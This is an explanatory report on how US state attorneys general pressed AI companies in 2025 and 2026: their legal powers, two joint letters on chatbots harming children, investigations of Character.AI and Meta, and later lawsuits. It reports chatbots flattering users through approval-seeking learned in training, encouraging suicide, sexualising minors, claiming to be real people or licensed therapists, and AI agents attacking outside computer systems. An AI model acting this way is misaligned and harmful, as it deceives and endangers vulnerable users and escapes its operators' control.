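# State Attorneys General and AI Risk: The 2025 Letters, Investigations and OpenAI Conditions, and What Followed

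## What state attorneys general can do to an AI company

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. In 2025, attorneys general began to press AI companies over harm to chatbot users, especially children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also attached safety conditions that year to the corporate restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2026, states sued OpenAI over harm to users, and California sued it over attacks on outside computer systems by AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The powers of the office are the first factor in whether attorneys general have become a new source of pressure for AI safety, and in how independent that pressure is of federal policy.

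### The office

The fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories each have an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the officials' nonpartisan national forum. Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot, and Tennessee's Supreme Court chooses in that state.

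Most state attorneys general owe their jobs to voters, not to a governor. *An Overview of the Office of State Attorney General* (Tierney, 2024) traces this arrangement to the distrust of royal power in the early states. Tierney, who held the office in Maine for ten years, notes that only the governors of Alaska and Wyoming can fire an attorney general. The president, by contrast, appoints the US attorney general and can remove that official at any time. State attorneys general still depend on legislatures for their budgets, and courts review what they do. Most of their lawyers spend their time advising and defending state agencies, but in consumer protection the office has no agency as its client and can pick its own cases.

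California's attorney general employs about 1,300 lawyers, by Tierney's count, while most offices have between 200 and 250. Only a fraction of these lawyers work on consumer matters. Stempson's *Consumer Protection* (2018), a chapter of NAAG's handbook on the office, put the staff of consumer protection divisions at between two and 45 people.

An attorney general represents the state and its residents as a group and does not act as anyone's personal lawyer. Parents who believe a chatbot injured their child can send the office a complaint, but they need their own lawyer to seek damages. The attorney general may still win restitution for consumers.

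State attorneys general can act against AI companies without a new AI statute. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its attorney general to enforce a law against "unfair or deceptive" practices, though these laws vary in reach and remedies, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* explains. They forbid kinds of conduct, whatever the technology. In April 2024 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office issued its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, which says state law covers AI to the same extent as any other product. Under the advisory, a supplier breaks the law by misrepresenting a system's safety or reliability, including through untested claims that bad actors cannot misuse it. The advisory also treats selling a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real use as unfair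 and deceptive. This is the view of the office that would bring the case, and a judge may read the statute more narrowly.

### Five powers

An attorney general's usual tool is a consumer protection suit, which can lead to an injunction, civil penalties, restitution or the loss of a license, according to NAAG. Companies often settle to avoid one. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarized patients' conditions for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the tool made up something serious) of less than one in 100,000. Texas investigators concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far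 to rely on them. The company denied any wrongdoing and said the deal was not a financial settlement, Healthcare Dive reported.

Pieces had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which an attorney general can accept without filing a complaint. If a company breaks such an assurance, the breach is typically prima facie evidence that it violated consumer protection law. A consent decree is more formal. The state files it with a complaint, and a company that disobeys it risks contempt of court.

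Most attorneys general can issue an investigative subpoena, which many statutes call a "civil investigative demand", to compel sworn statements, written answers and documents before filing a lawsuit. Few private litigants have a similar power. According to NAAG, attorneys general investigating Equifax, a credit reporting company that lost data on nearly 150 million people in 2017, found before any trial that the company had known about a critical flaw in its software and failed to fix it. Equifax settled with fifty attorneys general, agreeing to a $425 million restitution fund, another $175 million to the states and an overhaul of its security practices. A similar demand to an AI company could cover internal safety tests or unpublished complaints about a chatbot.

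Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. A typical defendant is a factory that pollutes a river, and the usual remedy is abatement, in which the defendant pays to fix the harm. On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico court applied this law to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and ordered it to fund a $567 million program on youth mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and ordered new safeguards for children, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). A jury had already returned a $375 million verdict that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harm its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The case was about social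 media, and one state court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. It matters to AI companies because a state can use a nuisance claim to challenge how a digital product works, even if it cannot prove that the company lied about the product.

Attorneys general can also sue on behalf of residents as *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". In 1890 the US Supreme Court described this as a power to prevent injury "to those who cannot protect themselves", in a passage that Stempson quotes. Congress has written versions of the power into federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13. An attorney general who has reason to believe that a company broke the act's rules can sue in federal court for the state's residents. If a chatbot company collected children's data unlawfully,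 an attorney general could sue without any family having to bring its own case.

Attorneys general supervise charities, a role largely separate from protecting customers. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists it among the standard duties of the office. A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors misuse its assets, so the attorney general represents the people the charity exists to serve. For OpenAI, which began as a Delaware nonprofit, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

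### Multistate actions and the tobacco precedent

A multistate action needs only two offices. Some actions start in standing NAAG working groups on subjects such as telecommunications, and others start when a few states come together over a single company. A few lead states and an executive committee do most of the work, while the other states take part with less effort. Tierney writes that the staff lawyers on such cases "essentially operate as a single national law firm". When the company settles, each state normally files a separate settlement in its own courts. The method dates from a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, and by 2021 it was producing 25 to 35 settlements a year.

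A joint letter takes much less work. A few attorneys general sponsor the text, others sign, and NAAG can send it for the group. In 2021 a bipartisan group wrote to Facebook to oppose Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children, and the company dropped the plan. Federal officials had also pressed the company, so the decision can't be credited to the letter alone. Such a letter has no legal force, but a company has reason to answer it because the signers can also issue subpoenas.

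The biggest multistate action ended in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998. States had filed dozens of lawsuits against cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smoking-related illness. The suits combined consumer protection and antitrust claims with claims for repayment of spending by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Fifty-two state and territory attorneys general then settled with the four largest companies. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately. More than 45 companies eventually joined the agreement, NAAG reports, and they must make annual payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States.

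Under the tobacco settlement, the companies paid more than $200 billion over the first 25 years and gave up cartoon advertising, marketing aimed at young people and paid placement in films and video games. They also had to dissolve three trade groups and publish the documents they had disclosed in the litigation, according to Tobacco Control Laws. Cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and the share of high school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. It is uncertain how much of the decline was due to the settlement, because taxes and smoking bans also changed over those years and NAAG, which helps run the agreement, is hardly a neutral judge of it. It is much more certain that the settlement changed how the industry did business across the country.

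Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products only in 2009, eleven years after the settlement. NAAG argues that the settlement still goes further than the FDA's authority in some respects. Because the companies accepted its terms by contract, they cannot challenge those terms as unconstitutional, as they might challenge an advertising ban imposed by a legislature. A state can likewise negotiate terms with an AI company that it might struggle to impose by law. But the tobacco states had dozens of pending lawsuits and large medical costs when they negotiated, and the cost of harm from chatbots is harder to calculate.

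### The record before 2025

Attorneys general had taken an interest in AI well before 2025, but much of their effort went into urging others to act. In September 2023 a bipartisan coalition of 54 of them, led by Mississippi, North Carolina, Oregon and South Carolina, wrote to congressional leaders about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The letter asked Congress to study the problem and propose legislation (NAAG, 2023), but made no demand of any AI company. The images that worried the attorneys general included real children's likenesses altered to depict abuse that never happened, and new depictions of children who had been abused, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Congress to Study and Respond to Harmful Effects* (2023).

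In July 2024 Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over the unlawful collection of facial recognition data. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called it the largest settlement any single state had ever won. The state reached its agreement with Pieces in September. In December Paxton opened investigations of Character.AI, whose users talk with AI-generated characters, and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. The investigations, under two Texas laws on data privacy and children's online safety, examined how the companies handled minors' data and what controls they gave parents.

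By the end of 2024, attorneys general had used existing law against an AI company and begun examining a chatbot service popular with children. They had not yet jointly confronted the leading developers over what chatbots told their users, and no state had set terms for how a developer should decide whether a model was safe to release.

### Independence from federal policy

In early 2025, the new Trump administration was planning to roll back the Biden administration's AI regulatory framework. In February, the law firm Orrick predicted in *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) that attorneys general would fill the gap with consumer protection law. California and New Jersey had just published guidance on how their existing laws applied to AI.

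That prediction concerns separate legal authority, which is only one meaning of "independent of federal policy". An attorney general can sue under a state statute without federal permission. But some of the authority state attorneys general have comes from Congress, as with children's online privacy, and Congress can also displace state law altogether, which is called preemption.

Attorneys general may use that authority only on issues that are already federal priorities, so having it doesn't show that they choose issues independently. They often bring consumer cases jointly with federal agencies. On contested national questions, according to Tierney, those outside the president's party are now expected to oppose the White House publicly, while the president's allies have reason to hold back. An action that attorneys general of both parties support, on a matter the federal government has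 left alone, is better evidence of independent judgment than a suit that follows party lines.

States have a harder time securing changes that survive federal opposition. A company might change its product after a state lawsuit, then change it back once a federal law removes the threat. The tobacco settlement shows that terms negotiated by states can govern an industry for a decade before a federal regulator has the power to act. The settlement is weaker evidence of what happens when the federal government sides with the company.

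"AI safety" covers both harm to users and catastrophic risk. When 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August 2025, they cited sexually suggestive conversations between chatbots and minors, according to NAAG. This kind of harm has already happened to people the state can identify, and it fits the ordinary pattern of a consumer case. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that an advanced system causes damage on the scale of a whole society, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A state would want to act on that risk before there was any victim, and the people in danger might never have used the product.

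Attorneys general's success in reducing harm to users is therefore weak evidence that they can press companies to reduce catastrophic risk. A company can make its chatbot much safer for teenagers without changing how it tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Consumer protection law applies to those tests mainly when a company has misled the public about them. Delaware had a more direct route through charity law, which it used to require OpenAI to keep a safety committee that can halt a model's release.

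## Two joint letters to chatbot companies, August and December 2025

State attorneys general first jointly confronted the leading chatbot developers by letter. On August 25, 2025, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to the chief executives of AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote again, to the companies' legal representatives, making 16 requests and setting a deadline. Neither letter had legal force, so together they are a fair test of how much attorneys general could get from AI companies by asking.

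### The August letter

In August 2025 Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about chatbots and Meta. One drew on leaked internal documents that set out what Meta's chatbots could say to children. According to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, one rule read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Quartz reported that the rules came with examples of supposedly acceptable exchanges. The other article was about an elderly man who died after forming a relationship with a chatbot.

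Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, distinguished this case from earlier inappropriate chatbot behavior with children because a company had approved the behavior in writing. In his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), he argued that a malfunctioning algorithm can be fixed, but that people who adopt guidelines allowing such behavior have authorized grooming.

Many of the signers had already complained to Meta. In April, Horwitz had reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Meta's chatbots would hold sexually explicit conversations with children. The next month, 28 attorneys general, led by South Carolina's, wrote to the company. They also objected that some of Meta's AI personas identified themselves as children and engaged in sexual role-play with adults, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing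 Feature* (2025). They asked whether Meta had deliberately removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play, whether the feature was still available and whether Meta would halt it. They gave Meta until June 10 to respond, according to the Virginia Attorney General.

Two Republicans, Skrmetti and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, and two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, led the August letter. The attorneys general of 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands signed it. Texas, which had opened its own investigation of Meta and Character.AI that month, did not sign.

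The letter has 13 addressees: the technology giants Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft; the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI; and the smaller Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Chai AI, Nomi AI, Replika and Luka. Luka is the company behind Replika, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General*, so the 13 addressees amount to 12 businesses. 404 Media counted 11 companies, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) lists 12, leaving out Character Technologies.

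These companies have little in common beyond chatbots. Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika offer companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also develop large general-purpose models, which puts them at the center of the debate over catastrophic risk, but the letter addressed them as makers of products that children use.

The attorneys general announced their "resolve to use every facet of our authority" to protect children, and ended with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They argued that conduct unlawful for a person is no more excusable when a machine does it, and that companies have a legal obligation to children as consumers because they profit from children's engagement. They cited two lawsuits. In one, the plaintiffs alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward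 suicide. In the other, the plaintiffs alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted that a teenager should kill his parents. The attorneys general also admitted that government watchdogs had moved too slowly on social media, and promised to do better with AI.

The letter was forceful, but it contained no questions, list of safeguards or deadline, and it did not ask the companies to reply. Its only rule was "Don't hurt kids", which the attorneys general called an "easy bright line". Some of them described the letter as more demanding than it was. Press releases from Tennessee and Illinois referred to a demand that company policies include guardrails against sexualizing children, and Kris Mayes of Arizona spoke of demanding "immediate and effective safeguards". The closest the letter came to this was a statement that young children should not face "intimate entanglements with flirty chatbots".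 The letter was too vague for a company to show that it had complied, or for the attorneys general to easily show that it had not.

The word "knowingly" also made the threat narrower than it sounds. It fits a company whose written rules permit the harmful conduct, as Meta's had, but it fits poorly when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager and nobody at the company intended it to. Reuters had also found rules that let Meta's chatbots produce false content and statements demeaning people for protected characteristics such as race. The attorneys general put these findings in a footnote and left them for later.

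The letter was easy to accept, and Replika agreed with all of it without promising anything new. In a reply that 404 Media printed in full, a spokesperson called the conduct described in the letter "indefensible on any AI platform" and said that Replika was for adults only, with age checks at sign-up and content filters. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

### Sycophantic and delusional outputs

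Attorneys general soon wrote more specific letters, including one from California and Delaware to OpenAI's board in September. The second joint letter to the industry, dated December 9 and addressed to the same 13 recipients, was the most detailed. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

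Attorneys general from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed the December letter. Alabama, Maryland, Michigan, Montana and Oregon signed it after not signing the August letter. Tennessee and North Carolina, which had helped lead the first letter, did not sign the second. Neither did California, where 11 of the 13 recipients have their listed addresses. California's October agreement with OpenAI does not explain its absence, since Delaware had also obtained commitments from OpenAI and still signed.

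President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in the same week, and Inside Investigator presented the letter as a response to it. But the letter's footnotes record visits to web pages on October 1 and October 15, so the lawyers were collecting material about two months before the order. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, connected the letter to federal policy after its release. In his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), he defended the right of states to regulate AI and "fill the inexcusable federal vacuum".

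The letter concerns sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs. A sycophantic output flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of truth or safety. The attorneys general traced it to a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". Their examples were replies that validate a user's doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive actions. A delusional output is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which includes anthropomorphic outputs, in which a chatbot presents itself as a living person.

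"Delusional" here describes the chatbot's reply, whatever the user's state of mind. The term is so broad that, at least as the letter words it, it covers a chatbot giving the wrong year for a battle. The letter's examples are far more serious. One chatbot told a user, "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". Another treated a user's doubts about the conversation as proof of the user's sanity.

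The attorneys general also offered a technical explanation for sycophancy. Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. People often prefer answers that match what they already believe, so a model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

In May 2025, OpenAI publicly described a case of this, and the letter cites that account. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT became better at pleasing people in the moment, at the expense of telling them what they needed to hear.

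This connects the December letter more closely to AI safety research than the August one. A model rewarded for approval, as a stand-in for helpfulness, can learn to seek approval instead. This is a standard example of an alignment failure, in which a system learns something other than what its developers wanted. The attorneys general had objected in August to a rule that people at Meta chose to write, whereas the behavior they objected to in December was something developers had produced by accident and did not fully know how to prevent.

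### The deaths and the evidence

The attorneys general cited six deaths in which reports had implicated chatbots:

- A 76-year-old New Jersey man died after a Meta chatbot invited him to New York. This was the subject of Horwitz's other Reuters article in August.
- A 35-year-old Florida man died in an encounter with police.
- A 56-year-old Connecticut man and his 83-year-old mother died in a murder-suicide.
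- A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide. His family's lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him to "join her", according to 9to5Mac.
- A 16-year-old in California died by suicide.

The letter also mentions domestic violence, hospitalizations for psychosis and poisonings. For the poisonings, it cites a medical case report on bromism, a rare illness caused by too much bromide. Another category is "delusional spirals", in which a chatbot reinforces a false belief over many exchanges. 9to5Mac gives the example of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who became convinced after repeated conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The attorneys general stress that some of the people harmed had no earlier vulnerability.

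A separate list covers conversations with children. In one, a bot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a bot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents. Other bots claimed to be real people who felt abandoned when a child left, or threatened to use weapons against adults who tried to separate them from a child.

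None of this evidence came from a completed state investigation. For the deaths, the attorneys general relied on news reports and a court order in the Florida family's lawsuit. These sources justify investigating the claims but do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. Eight of the ten items in the list of children's conversations cite the same report, in which the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action examined children's accounts on Character.AI. That report is weak evidence about other recipients of the letter, such as Apple and Anthropic.

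The attorneys general wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints, though they did not say how many or about which companies. According to a figure they cited, 72 percent of teenagers had interacted with an AI chatbot, so even an uncommon failure could reach many children.

### The laws the companies may have broken

The attorneys general had named no statute in August. In December they told the companies they were "concerned that you are violating" four kinds of legal duty: to warn users of risks, not to market defective products, not to engage in unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They also described sycophantic and anthropomorphic outputs as dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users and impair their ability to choose freely. An example would be a chatbot that says it will be lonely if the user logs off.

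The consumer protection argument is the strongest of these, since misrepresenting a chatbot's safety is ordinary deception. Product liability is harder to establish because a state or a family would have to show that a chatbot's words amount to a product defect and that a safer design was available.

The criminal theory is more ambitious. The attorneys general wrote that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime, to coerce a person into suicide or to corrupt a minor by encouraging a sexual offense, and that developers "may be held accountable" for what their chatbots say. Legislatures wrote such laws with human offenders in mind. Prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused person knew or intended, which is difficult when no employee chose the chatbot's words. The attorneys general also wrote that chatbots may be giving mental health advice without a license.

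Two states had laws aimed more directly at online services for children. Maryland bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests and requires companies to assess the impact of their products. Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code imposes a duty of care toward children.

The weakest claim is that chatbots violate parents' constitutional rights when they tell children to keep secrets. The attorneys general cited Supreme Court cases such as *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, which struck down an Oregon law requiring children to attend public school. Those cases limit what governments may do to families, and do not by themselves give a parent or a state a claim against a private company.

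### The sixteen requests

The attorneys general then asked the companies to adopt 16 safeguards. Several resemble practices that researchers, developers and lawmakers had already proposed or adopted for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to testing new models for dangerous capabilities. A September 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk. The table compares each request with such practices.

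| Request in the December letter | Similar practice for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, with training for the people who provide RLHF ratings | Partly: published safety frameworks |
| 2. Safety tests before release | Yes: tests for dangerous capabilities |
| 3. Recall procedures | Partly: plans to withdraw or restrict a dangerous model |
| 4. Permanent on-screen warnings | No |
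| 5. Policies to reduce dark patterns | No |
| 6. Separation of revenue goals from safety decisions | Yes: safety committees with power over releases |
| 7. Named executives responsible for safety, with staff performance measures tied to it | Yes: officers responsible for a safety framework |
| 8. Outside audits, child safety assessments and independent testing | Yes, except for the child safety assessments |
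| 9. Public incident logs and response times | Yes: reports of serious incidents |
| 10. Notices to users exposed to harmful outputs | No |
| 11. Public reporting on training data and likely weaknesses | Partly: technical documents published with new models |
| 12. Publication of safety test results before release | Yes: safety reports on new models |
| 13. Complaint channels and protection for employees who raise concerns | Yes: whistleblower protection |
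| 14. Blocks on unlawful outputs to children's accounts | No |
| 15. A protocol for reporting dangerous conversations to police, clinicians or parents | No |
| 16. Conversations suited to the user's age | No |

Seven of the 16 have a close counterpart in frontier AI safety, and three have a partial one. The other six have none and are mostly consumer protection measures or rules for children's accounts.

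The attorneys general asked companies to run "reasonable and appropriate" tests before release to ensure that their models do not produce harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. No test can ensure that, because testers see only a small sample of what a model might say. Brooks, whose case is described in the letter, reached his false belief over repeated conversations, so a test that grades one reply at a time could easily miss the problem. A useful test would have to simulate long conversations with a user who is becoming increasingly unwell.

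The attorneys general wanted any company that could not stop dangerous outputs to recall the product through procedures with "provable track records of success". They pointed to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of household goods. A chatbot can be easier to recall than household goods because a company that runs it on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. But a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and Meta had released downloadable models.

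**On-screen warnings.** The attorneys general asked companies to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently visible on the screen where the user types. This is the most conventional request, similar to a label on a medicine bottle. It would help a state prove whether users had been warned, but would probably do less for a person who already believes the chatbot is alive.

The attorneys general asked companies to name the executives responsible for output safety and product releases, which would let investigators know whom to question when something went wrong. They also asked companies to include safety outcomes alongside growth and revenue in performance measures for employees and leaders, and to keep revenue out of decisions about model safety.

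**Incident reporting.** The attorneys general wanted a public log of incidents and corrections, statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and a published timeline for responses, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They also wanted companies that detected sycophantic or delusional outputs to publish the specific changes they then made to training data, fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behavior) and evaluations. Because "delusional" is defined broadly, this request, read literally, would have a company publish its training changes whenever it corrected a factual error. Companies could reasonably object that this would expose trade secrets and make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones.

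The letter asked companies to have independent auditors examine their models and to let state and federal regulators review the audits. It also asked them to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company". This may be the most far-reaching of the 16 requests, because a company that controls publication can stop testers from warning the public about a product it wants to sell.

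Many of these ideas were not new. In November 2025, Georgetown Law (2025) had proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy. The request for test results before release also addressed a recent complaint about OpenAI. According to the *Tech Brief*, the company launched its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025 before publishing a safety report. The next day, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and removed mass manipulation from the risks the framework covered before release. Mass manipulation was probably the risk in the framework closest to the attorneys general's concerns.

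As worded, some requests cover more than chatbot conversations. The attorneys general asked for audits of "models", independent evaluation of "systems" and the exclusion of revenue from decisions about "model safety", without limiting any of these to sycophancy. An outside tester with that kind of access could also check whether a model helps with cyberattacks. But the attorneys general did not ask for such a test, and their letter does not mention biological weapons, attacks on computer systems or loss of human control.

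### What the companies answered and changed

The attorneys general asked each company to commit to the safeguards by January 16, 2026, a little over five weeks after the letter, and to schedule a meeting with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices.

No company appears to have published a reply to the 16 requests by the deadline, though some may have answered privately, since the attorneys general asked for responses by email. Six weeks after the deadline, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, listed the letter among his recent work on technology in *Attorney General Sunday Embraces Collaboration in Combatting Harmful Tech, A.I* (2026). He described it as a demand for answers but reported no answers or commitments. His office would have had good reason to announce any promises from OpenAI or Google. The same list mentions "engagement with" xAI over a separate letter about nonconsensual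 sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok.

Companies changed their products, but it is hard to give the letters much credit. Georgetown Law noted in November 2025, before the second letter, that OpenAI and other firms were already promising to take mental health more seriously. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That was seven months after the deadline, and Florida had already sued the company. Private plaintiffs were also suing it and had filed dozens of cases by October. Either Florida's suit or the private ones could have influenced OpenAI more than the letters did.

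OpenAI's advertised changes also cover only part of the list. Parental controls, break reminders and models suited to a user's age match the requests about children's accounts, but the changes do not include a public incident log or outside testers free to publish without the company's approval. Those two requests were the closest to frontier AI safety, and they would have given outsiders some power over the company.

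### What a letter can do without legal force

The record so far supports the objection that a letter binds nobody. Ignoring the December letter broke no law, and missing its deadline carried no penalty. Any legal duties a company had came from existing statutes and court decisions. Attorneys general cannot create a duty to hire auditors by asking for one, even when 42 of them ask together.

The usual reply is that a letter puts a company on notice. In many lawsuits over dangerous products, it matters whether the maker knew or should have known of the danger. Some consumer protection laws reserve civil penalties, or the largest ones, for willful violations. After December 9, none of the 13 recipients could plausibly claim in court that it had never heard that chatbots might reinforce delusions. The letter also gives states a dated list of precautions the companies could have taken. The law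 firm Fox Rothschild read the letter as a warning about liability and extended the warning to companies in any industry that use someone else's chatbot to deal with customers.

The letter was less useful as proof of notice against OpenAI than against most of the other companies, because OpenAI had written in a May 2025 post that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional reliance. A state could prove OpenAI's knowledge from that post alone. For a smaller firm that had made no such admission, the letter might be the best available evidence that it knew of the risk.

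The letters may also have helped prepare later cases. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on June 12, 2026, for a coalition of 42 states. James had signed both letters. The subpoena covered sycophancy and the treatment of minors, both subjects of the December letter, as well as advertising and health data. It was a legally binding demand for records, and it came five months after a deadline that had produced no public commitments.

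In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona accused the company of hiding its use of "dark patterns" such as anthropomorphism and sycophancy to make users dependent, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The December 2025 letter had made nearly the same argument.

The list of plaintiffs gives less support to the idea that letters lead to lawsuits. Five of the eight states had signed the December letter, or 63 percent, compared with 76 percent of all states. Arizona and Nebraska had signed only the August letter, and Kansas had signed neither. Of the eight states that led one letter or the other, only West Virginia was among the October plaintiffs. Signing a letter required little of a state, so most states did it, and it is a poor predictor of which of them would go to court.

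Attorneys general still used the method later, for a different kind of danger. In August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, state attorneys general (2026) told the company in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also warned that its inability to control its products might pose an imminent risk, a concern that appeared in neither 2025 letter.

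## Investigations of Meta and Character.AI over children's use of chatbots

Character.AI received both joint letters, but states had begun investigating it well before the first. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021. It offers companion chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. Families sued the company, then states did, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Between the first lawsuits and the bankruptcy, it adopted a major safeguard for children without a court order, and the bankruptcy has tested how durable that safeguard is.

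### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court that October, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. She alleged that the chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. His death was one of the six that attorneys general cited in their December 2025 letter.

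After Garcia sued, Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Another lawsuit followed in federal court in Texas on December 9, 2024, over conversations that allegedly promoted self-harm to minors. Three days later, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and fourteen other companies. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that testers posing as 13-year-olds had easily reached explicit conversations, and that the app had been rated 12+ until July 2024.

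The families' lawyers did some of the states' early work by putting detailed allegations on the public record, which state investigators could check against the company's documents.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

Paxton announced a second investigation on August 18, 2025, a week before the first joint letter. It covered Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. His office suspected the platforms of deceptive trade practices and of misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, 2025). Some characters had names such as "psychologist" or "therapist", which could suggest professional credentials (JURIST, *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*, 2025). The office also accused chatbots of inventing qualifications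 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies*, 2025).

A deception claim of this kind is easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim. Garcia had to connect a chatbot's words to her son's suicide, while Texas would have to show that a child or parent could reasonably have mistaken the chatbot for real mental health care, whether or not anyone came to harm. It is hard to decide who made the false statement, since users write many of the characters. Character.AI could also point to the disclaimers it displayed in chats, though a disclaimer counts for less if the chatbot then claims to be licensed.

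In a related privacy theory, Paxton's office objected that chatbots claimed to offer private, trustworthy counseling. People reveal more when they think a conversation is confidential, and the claim of privacy is false if the company keeps the conversation and uses it for other purposes. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, later documented a test in which a Character.AI therapist character promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones notes that Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions, according to the company's own documentation.

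The most useful evidence for Texas would be internal records of how many minors used therapist characters, what staff knew about those characters and what happened to the conversations afterward. Texas could demand such records by investigative subpoena. The inquiry mattered more to Character.AI, which depended on a single product, than to Meta, which had many other businesses and was already answering states about its rules for chatbots' conversations with children.

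### The ban on open-ended chats

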